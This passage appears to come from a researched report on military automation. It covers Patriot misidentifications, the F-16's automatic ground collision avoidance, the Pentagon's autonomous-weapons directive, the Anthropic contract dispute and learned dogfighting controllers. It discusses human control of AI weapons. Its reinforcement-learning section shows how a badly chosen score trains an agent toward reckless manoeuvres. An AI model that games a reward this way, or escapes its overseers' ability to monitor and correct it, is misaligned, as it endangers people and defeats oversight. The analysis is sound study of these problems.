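The Army made its 2005 statement before Bode and Watts's report, in response to a narrower criticism. It promised to correct the faults that led to the accidents, but did not address whether a person in a control van can judge a computer's classification in the time available. The results of the 2006 test suggest that correcting equipment and procedures was not enough.

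### Patriot up to 2026

Later incidents show how hard it can be to establish what a Patriot did. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, a Patriot was suspected first, according to ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion then moved to a Kuwaiti fighter. All six aircrew survived. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Both cases show that people in cockpits also misidentify friendly aircraft, but neither is evidence against Patriot.

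A Patriot missile was involved in an explosion over Bahrain on 9 March 2026 that injured 32 people and damaged homes. Bahrain and the United States at first blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later acknowledged the Patriot's involvement (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) and said the missile had hit a drone above the neighbourhood (Airwars, 2026). Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, found no drone debris and concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the area. If Bahrain is right, the operators chose a real target but the interception endangered the people below. If there was no drone there, investigators would need the battery's data to learn whether the crew, the computer or the missile was at fault.

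The war has also changed the mix of objects that Patriot crews must sort. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* calls the war the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history and says it is forcing the Army to rethink its strategy. Heavy attacks make any given alarm more likely to be real than in 2003. But many of the attackers are now drones, which can fly at the speeds and heights of ordinary aircraft, so speed and flight path are less useful for telling them from friendly traffic than they are for ballistic missiles.

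## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. This reverses the roles in Patriot, whose operators were supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. Unlike early autopilots, which a pilot had to engage, Auto GCAS can take over when the pilot is unconscious.

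In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft cleared the ground by less than 3,000 feet, which it would have covered in about three seconds at its earlier rate of descent. The student needed perhaps 30 seconds to regain control, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA.

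### How the system decides

The stored recovery manoeuvre is always the same, a roll to wings level followed by a 5-g pull-up, or a gentler one at low speed. The computer only has to decide when to start it. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, a dissertation by an Air Force colonel, explains the process, which the computer repeats 12 times a second:

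1. Satellite navigation and the aircraft's motion sensors supply its position and movement. The system does not rely on radar to map the ground, because an enemy could detect the signal.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began the recovery manoeuvre now.
3. It reads the height of the surrounding ground from a stored map and reduces the data to a simple profile.
4. It compares the path with the profile plus a safety margin. If the path is clear, it does nothing.
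5. If the path is no longer clear, the flight control computer flies the manoeuvre. When the aircraft is banked more than 90 degrees, it rolls first and delays the pull, which would otherwise steer the aircraft towards the ground.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

Step 2 allows for steep dives that the pilot intends. A pilot attacking a ground target may point the aircraft straight at the earth, which is safe as long as there is still room to pull out.

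Automatic ground collision avoidance depends on an accurate terrain map. The military's older elevation data came from decades of separate surveys, and some heights were wrong by hundreds of feet. Engineers found these data unsuitable and preferred a radar survey made from the space shuttle Endeavour in February 2000.

### Why preventing crashes comes third

The designers ranked their priorities. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the mission, and only then prevent collisions.

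Under the first rule, the system shuts itself off when its data may be unreliable. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of a doubtful reading of which way up the aircraft is, which could cause the computer to pull towards the ground. When the system is off, the pilot loses its protection but is no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

The second rule ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and then it cannot protect them. The Navy had already met this problem with a ground-warning system it introduced in 1997. Suplisson reports that needless warnings eroded pilots' confidence until they generally disabled the system before take-off.

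The Air Force therefore measured what pilots would tolerate. In tests from January to October 1997, pilots flew towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery when they felt they should, going lower on each run as long as they were comfortable. They rated their anxiety after each recovery. Pilots considered a recovery a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still work, so the designers allowed the system to act only within those 1.5 seconds.

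As a simplified example, suppose an F-16 is diving at 450 knots, or 760 feet per second, over flat ground with its wings already level. In a 5 g pull-up, one g roughly offsets gravity, and the other four bend the flight path into an arc with a radius of 760² ÷ (4 × 32.2), or about 4,500 feet.

| Dive angle | Height lost per second before the pull-up | Height lost in the pull-up | Greatest height at which the system may act |
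|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 200 ft | 150 ft | 450 ft |
| 30° | 380 ft | 600 ft | 1,170 ft |
| 60° | 660 ft | 2,240 ft | 3,230 ft |

The designers of Auto GCAS measured the margin in time instead of height because no single minimum altitude would work for all three dives. A floor of 3,230 feet would protect the aircraft in the steepest dive but would interrupt a shallow attack long before it became dangerous.

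A warning must come earlier than an automatic recovery because the pilot needs time to react. In 1995, a fault in automated bombing software sent a test F-16 into a 5-g roll towards the ground from 500 feet. The collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did, and engineers calculated that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet, putting it 185 feet below ground level.

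Pilots insisted on the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction sent the aircraft below its minimum altitude. This changed the team's attitude to overrides, but the operational system still has one, according to Defence Blog. An alert pilot is therefore on the loop, with a moment to object, but an unconscious pilot cannot object and a disoriented one may override a correct recovery.

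### Thirty years from test to service

Auto GCAS began as a safety aid for another automated system. In 1984 engineers were using an experimental F-16 to test software that flew 5-g bombing runs at 200 feet, and they added an automatic recovery to protect the pilots. The recovery was designed for flat ground, so they tested over dry lakebeds. A version with a terrain map flew 118 test flights between 1991 and 1993. Joint tests with Sweden in 1997 and 1998 solved most of the remaining problems, but then the funding ran out.

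Pilots also delayed the system. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, says the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives.

Funding returned after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the armed forces in 2003 to halve their accidents. A Pentagon working group estimated in 2006 that automatic systems on four types of fighter could save 65 pilots and 100 aircraft, worth $4.8 billion, by 2035. Between 2007 and 2010 a new programme made 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries. The Air Force began fitting the system to its newer F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. The F-35 received the system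 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

The Navy took longer to adopt an automatic system. It received money for one on its F/A-18 Super Hornets in 2010 but could not justify the cost of verifying the software. No Super Hornet had flown into the ground since 2004, and the Navy credited an improved warning system with a significant fall in such crashes across its F/A-18s. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy would start fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and to Growlers, their electronic-warfare version.

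### Crashes and saves

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft works properly but the pilot does not recover in time. The pilot may have blacked out under high g, run short of oxygen, lost track of which way is up or fixated on a target. Suplisson counts 29 F-16s, F/A-18s and F-22s and 23 pilots lost this way between 2000 and 2013. The F-16 accounted for 17 of the aircraft and 14 of the pilots. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a military news release, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

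The laboratory's official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither source gives an end date, so the difference may be a single recent case. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

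These numbers are close to what the 2006 working group expected. It predicted the system would save 17 F-16s between 2011 and 2025, slightly more than one a year. At that rate, a system introduced in September 2014 would have saved about 13 by the end of 2025.

Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The system can act up to 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment, so a conscious pilot might occasionally have recovered unaided. In cases like the one over Arizona, there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash.

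The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. This is the developers' estimate from the test programme, which sorted past F-16 accidents into nine categories and flew 48 tests across them. It applies to known types of accident, and the sources give no count of crashes the system has failed to prevent in service.

### What pilots told the researchers

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued the reliability they had seen and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a recovery approaches, helped them anticipate what the aircraft would do.

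The researchers also worried that pilots would trust the system too much. Pilots who expect it to step in may fly more aggressively, and could use the chevrons to judge how much lower they can go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had.

Test pilots who know a system well are not typical users, and Skoog, one of the study's authors, had worked on the system's tests. Later research studied pilots in ordinary service. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Those who thought the system easy to use also tended to think it useful, but the relationship was only medium-sized, which makes sense for a system that requires no action from the pilot. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots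 in the field.

### Why pilots let the computer take over

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, so the pilot keeps command of the mission. Skoog told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most of the pilots the system saved did not realise it had been flying the aircraft.

The computer also has an easier question to answer than Patriot's. It needs to know whether a path clears the ground, which depends on position, speed and a map. It does not have to work out what an unknown object is or what somebody intends. No machine learning is involved, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, so engineers can trace each decision to a written rule. (A later section covers the use of such systems as a safety layer under learned controllers.)

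Engineers could also measure false alarms before the system entered service. They ran test flights toward real mountains, triggered hundreds of recoveries and asked pilots whether each one came too early. Patriot's developers could not simulate a missile war in airspace full of friendly aircraft, so they learned how often the system misidentified jets only after it had killed people.

A machine can have these advantages and still be unsafe to delegate to. The Phalanx gun also acts within seconds on a physical test, yet it has hit a friendly ship and a friendly aircraft. Auto GCAS has no target, so an error would mainly endanger the pilot who chose to leave it on, though an unexpected pull-up could also endanger others in a close formation.

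The F-16's agility also helps, because it can climb over most obstacles at the last moment. Transport and bomber aircraft cannot, and had no comparable system when Suplisson wrote. In 2012 NASA tested automatic ground collision avoidance on a small drone that climbed poorly. The software caused no needless recoveries when it could turn left, turn right or pull straight up. After the team disabled the turns, it caused many, because the drone had to start climbing long before it reached a hill.

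## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the dispute over it

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers Patriot, Phalanx and LRASM. It does not apply to Auto GCAS, which can take the controls from a pilot, because Auto GCAS has no target. The Defense Department issued the policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed forces and the Pentagon's agencies, but it is not a law, and the department can rewrite it or make exceptions.

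The central rule of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a human in the loop. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, takes the rule to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A commander can study an area, decide to launch, and leave the weapon to choose its targets there.

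The directive does not require a human on the loop either, because the Pentagon may also approve a weapon that nobody can watch or stop after launch. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### What developers have to show

All weapons under the directive, semi-autonomous or autonomous, must go through realistic testing. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

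- works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise breaks it off or asks an operator for further input;
- is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and know how to switch its functions on and off. If engineers change the software, they must test it again.

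The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was worded more strictly. It called for measures that would "ensure" these results, and it set a limit on time but not on area. The 2023 version explains that minimising failures means reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission. No test can prove that a weapon will never hit the wrong target, so the newer wording is more honest, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

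These rules address several of the faults behind the Patriot accidents, such as the untested assumption that operators would catch the computer's errors. The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and to make sure they understand its limitations.

The directive also requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's general principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

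### Two reviews and four exemptions

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can block the weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
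| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Displays, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and engineers have shown that they can correct the software quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the reviewers must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must check that somebody will monitor the weapon's data and surroundings for changes that could cause failures.

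An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is hard to apply to machine learning because engineers may retrain a model every few weeks. The directive encourages fast updates by requiring tests of whether engineers can reprogram the system with new data, but it doesn't specify how much a retrained model must differ from the old one before officials must review the weapon again.

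Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- **Supervised defences of places and vehicles with people in them**, against attacks that are too fast or too large to handle otherwise. These may select only "materiel" as targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- **Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations, again against materiel only. The Pentagon added this exemption in 2023.
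- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment**, such as some radio jammers.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing rules and the standard of human judgement. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons, unguided bombs, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon. Software that only proposes targets may therefore fall outside it, even if it strongly influences an attack.

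The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version expressly ruled out waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

The 2023 revision also dropped a condition about lost communications. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could skip the senior review only if it was designed not to choose its own targets when communications failed. Dropping the condition makes little difference, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and would need the review anyway.

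Observers disagree about what the revision was for. Horowitz called the changes minor, and said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense quotes a complaint that under the old version it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" to start a review. The new version names an office to receive applications and sets up a working group to advise on them. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, says the revision seems designed to make such weapons easier to introduce. Both descriptions can be true, since more weapons will get through a review if developers know how to start and complete it.

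### Three weapons under the rules

| Weapon and use | What selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base | The computer, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt as a defence |
| LRASM, fired at one chosen ship | The crew | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| LOCAAS, searching an area for missile launchers | The munition | Autonomous | Required twice |

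Patriot's exemption covers the way it was being used when it killed Lieutenant White in 2003. An aircraft counts as materiel even with a crew inside, so the ban on selecting people as targets would not have protected him. A supervised weapon must also let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but less than ten seconds passed between the launch and the missile hitting White's aircraft. The exemption is reasonable for a base under missile attack, because a person approving each shot would be too slow. But under it, senior officials do not have to review the kind of autonomous weapon with the longest record of hitting friendly aircraft.

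LRASM is exempt because of how the Navy intends to use it. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that probability, so a crew could follow the procedures and still have a one-in-five chance of hitting the wrong ship. If a crew set the same missile to attack any warship in its library, the missile would be operating as an autonomous weapon and would lose the exemption.

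The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because of worry about its long searches over wide areas. The munition would need both reviews if the department revived it. Its designers would have to address that worry by showing that it kept to the time and area the commander intended.

Golden Dome's proposed orbital interceptors are harder to classify. They would defend a whole country by attacking rockets over enemy territory, but the exemption is for "local defense". The 2023 version allows the weapons in a networked defence to be somewhere other than the place they protect. Officials could interpret that wording broadly enough to cover a weapon in orbit, or could decide that a system on this scale should have a senior review.

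### A tank formation that scatters

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Just Security argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly such a group must be defined, and gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

The directive is clearer than this criticism suggests. A group must be discrete, like "a particular formation of enemy tanks", not a general class or a particular model of tank. A commander who selects one formation has therefore not selected every tank of that model in the district.

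A drone may be unable to tell the formation's tanks from other enemy tanks. In a made-up example, the formation has ten tanks, and other enemy tanks of the same model are scattered around the district at an average of one per 50 square km. If the drones searched only the 5 square km where the formation was last seen, they would come across an average of 0.1 other tanks. Twenty minutes after the sighting, the ten could be anywhere in about 560 square km, which would also contain about 11 others. More than half of the tanks the swarm might find there would not belong to the formation the commander chose.

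What the drones do next determines which rules apply:

- If they look where the formation was, find nothing, and abandon the attack or ask for instructions, they remain semi-autonomous.
- If a reconnaissance aircraft has followed each tank and sends the drones its new position, the commander's selection still holds.
- If they widen the search by themselves and attack any matching tank, they are selecting targets from a general class. A swarm built to do this needs the senior review.

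The wider search might be lawful, since all these tanks belong to the enemy. But the commander judged the risk to civilians only around one formation, not in the other 560 square km. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war.

The uncertainty is greatest when the swarm does not do what its makers intended. The directive classifies a weapon by what it is "intended" to engage, so drones that often confuse one formation with another could keep the semi-autonomous label. Setting a maximum error rate, or a maximum time between the sighting and the attack, would make the label harder to abuse.

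### "Appropriate" judgement or "meaningful" control

The American government deliberately chose a flexible phrase. In 2016 its mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. A Phalanx gun has only seconds to destroy an incoming missile, so a rule that somebody must approve each shot would make it useless. A slow search for vehicles near a town may leave time to consult a person about every target, and a rule loose enough for the Phalanx would permit almost anything in that search.

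Critics object that the directive's call for "appropriate" human judgment sets no minimum. The officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon, and they can approve one that nobody supervises. The critics want a firmer standard, usually "meaningful human control", which generally means that a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, understand how the weapon will behave, and have the time and means to stop it.

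Defenders of the directive can reply that "meaningful" is equally vague, and Just Security also calls the term ambiguous. They can also point out that human control has often failed to prevent mistakes, as when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after carrying out each firing step by hand.

That reply works against a rule that requires only a person at the controls. It is weaker against the fuller version, because the Vincennes' captain could have held fire but lacked an accurate picture of the aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information and training to question their computer. Testers can also measure whether crews have enough knowledge, understanding and time by giving them false alarms in a simulator and counting how many they catch. The directive already calls for understandable displays and limits on time and area, so it partly meets the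 critics' standard. The main remaining disagreement is whether some weapons should be prohibited even if Pentagon officials approve them.

Other governments are divided on the same question. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that a UN conference had agreed that month to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but had left open whether they would be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a non-binding agreement.

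### Anthropic and the power to set limits

In early 2026 the dispute shifted from the wording of the directive to that of contracts. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. In his strategy memo of the same date, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do quite what people want.

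Anthropic, an American AI company, objected. Its model Claude was the first commercial large language model cleared for use on classified networks, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* traces the quarrel to reports that American forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked the Pentagon about this, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. (A later section covers the use of Claude in targeting.)

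Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon, except on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

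The government refused these terms for two main reasons. First, the Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that a private company should not restrict what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Second, the government held that forces relying on a model in combat cannot risk its supplier switching it off or altering it because the company dislikes a mission.

The directive helps explain why Anthropic wanted a contractual limit. "Any lawful use" includes autonomous weapons, because the directive permits them after a review that the deputy secretary can waive. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, but changing a contract requires both parties to agree. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails.

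A contract is nevertheless a poor way to govern weapons. Voters cannot remove a company's managers, who may not know the classified facts that make a use reasonable or reckless. Each supplier could set different limits, and the Pentagon could avoid one supplier's limits by buying from a more accommodating company, as it began to do after its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep only Claude out of autonomous weapons, not other companies' AI.

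In February and March, the Pentagon responded by starting to replace Claude and designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration cancelled the company's federal contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two parallel lawsuits and won a preliminary injunction in March.

Courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks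 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

These rulings concern how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that insists on limits, and leave open who should set limits on autonomous weapons. Congress is better placed to set them than a company or the Pentagon, because it answers to voters and its rules would apply to every supplier.

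### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that it came from the Anthropic dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

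The memorandum also ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which is mainly to adopt AI faster. The president did not tell the Pentagon to keep or remove the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The policy could make the directive stricter in one respect, because it requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this would rule out AI-guided weapons that nobody can contact after launch, which the 2023 directive allows. The Pentagon may well read it more loosely, for example by counting software corrections between missions as corrective action.

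No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the latest known text.

Congress has added three reporting duties to recent defence laws, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it and how long it should last. Basumallik and colleagues note that this leaves a gap, because the Pentagon does not have to report again if a waiver runs past its expected end.

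### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence law for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would turn much of the directive into law. Besides its clause on nuclear launch, it contains detailed rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
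- give operators adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

Under the draft, the Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology and does not oppose autonomous weapons.

The record-keeping rules would remedy the lack of records that hampered investigators after the Vincennes shot down the airliner and after the Scud attack at Dhahran. A register of near misses could also have given the Army a reason to doubt Patriot's automatic mode before 2003.

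The supervision rules are harder to put into practice. An anti-ship missile or a drone in a jammed area may have no radio link that would let someone stop it, so a law requiring a live link would exclude such weapons. They could comply if a timer that ends the search after ten minutes counted as a means of termination, but nobody would be supervising them in the ordinary sense.

The draft also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not specify what that judgment would involve. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argues that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". But under the draft, a person could exercise that judgment when launching the weapon and let an algorithm choose the targets. The draft does not mention the directive's waiver,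 so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review.

The House of Representatives preferred to leave more to the Pentagon. Its version would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Pentagon would then at least have to decide in advance who is responsible for the drones that chase scattered tanks.

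The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on both chambers' versions. Congress had not yet passed it, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled everything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The committee did not say in its announcement whether the negotiated text keeps the Senate's broader rules.

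Any new rules would also have to be enforced. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for making sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The directive already relies on the office to set testing standards and approve test plans for major weapons, so the cut would weaken enforcement of the current rules as well as the proposed ones.

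### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

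A new command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Senate committee's June draft had proposed a similar command. But the memo says that if no legislation passes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission statement it quotes is about building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the work of an armed service, such as developing and buying equipment. The 2023 directive requires the heads of the military departments, the commander of special operations forces, and the directors of defence agencies to test autonomous weapons and submit them for review. Unless the update gives the new command's chief the same duties, the directive will not clearly assign them for weapons that the command develops itself.

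## Machine-learning pilots: the X-62A tests and uncrewed wingmen

In December 2022, a machine-learning program took control of the X-62A in flight over California. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. The program had learned to dogfight in a simulator, without human-written rules for its manoeuvres. The Air Force now wants uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters, with one pilot supervising several of them.

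### Written and learned control logic

Engineers can trace every recovery by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system to a rule in its program, but a learned controller has no such rules. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of additions and multiplications that turns measurements such as speed and altitude into commands for the stick and throttle. Even a small network with 10 inputs, two layers of 256 units and four outputs has about 70,000 adjustable numbers. Training sets all of them, and none corresponds to an instruction like "stay above 5,000 feet", so an engineer can read them all without knowing what the aircraft will do.

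A network also produces a command for any measurements it receives, including combinations that never came up in training, and usually gives no warning when the command is unreliable. Hand-written programs fail in unforeseen conditions too, as Patriot's did at Dhahran, but there engineers could find the faulty calculation and correct it. A network's errors can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so engineers usually train it further on the cases it got wrong. This changes thousands of numbers at once and may spoil manoeuvres that worked before, so results from earlier tests can't be assumed to hold for the retrained network.

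Engineers accept these drawbacks because a fight against a skilled opponent can develop in too many ways for hand-written rules to cover well.

### Learning to dogfight in simulation

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") improves by trial and error:

1. A simulator gives the agent the position, speed and heading of both aircraft.
2. The agent issues a stick and throttle command, at first almost at random.
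3. The simulator calculates where both aircraft will be a fraction of a second later.
4. A formula written by engineers awards points, for example for getting behind the opponent, and deducts them for hitting the ground.
5. The training software adjusts the network so that commands followed by high scores become more likely. The cycle then repeats over a very large number of simulated fights.

Engineers choose the scoring and training produces the tactics, so a badly chosen score leads to bad behaviour. Suppose a win earns 50 points and a crash loses 100. A manoeuvre with a 5 percent risk of crashing then loses 5 points on average, and training will reinforce the manoeuvre if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. No air force would accept that trade-off in peacetime with a pilot aboard.

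DARPA held a competition for such agents, the AlphaDogfight Trials, as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the best agent beat an expert human pilot in the 2020 final. The runner-up had also beaten a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The runner-up's designers trained several networks for different parts of a fight and another to choose among them. This makes the agent a little easier to inspect, since engineers can at least see which network was in control.

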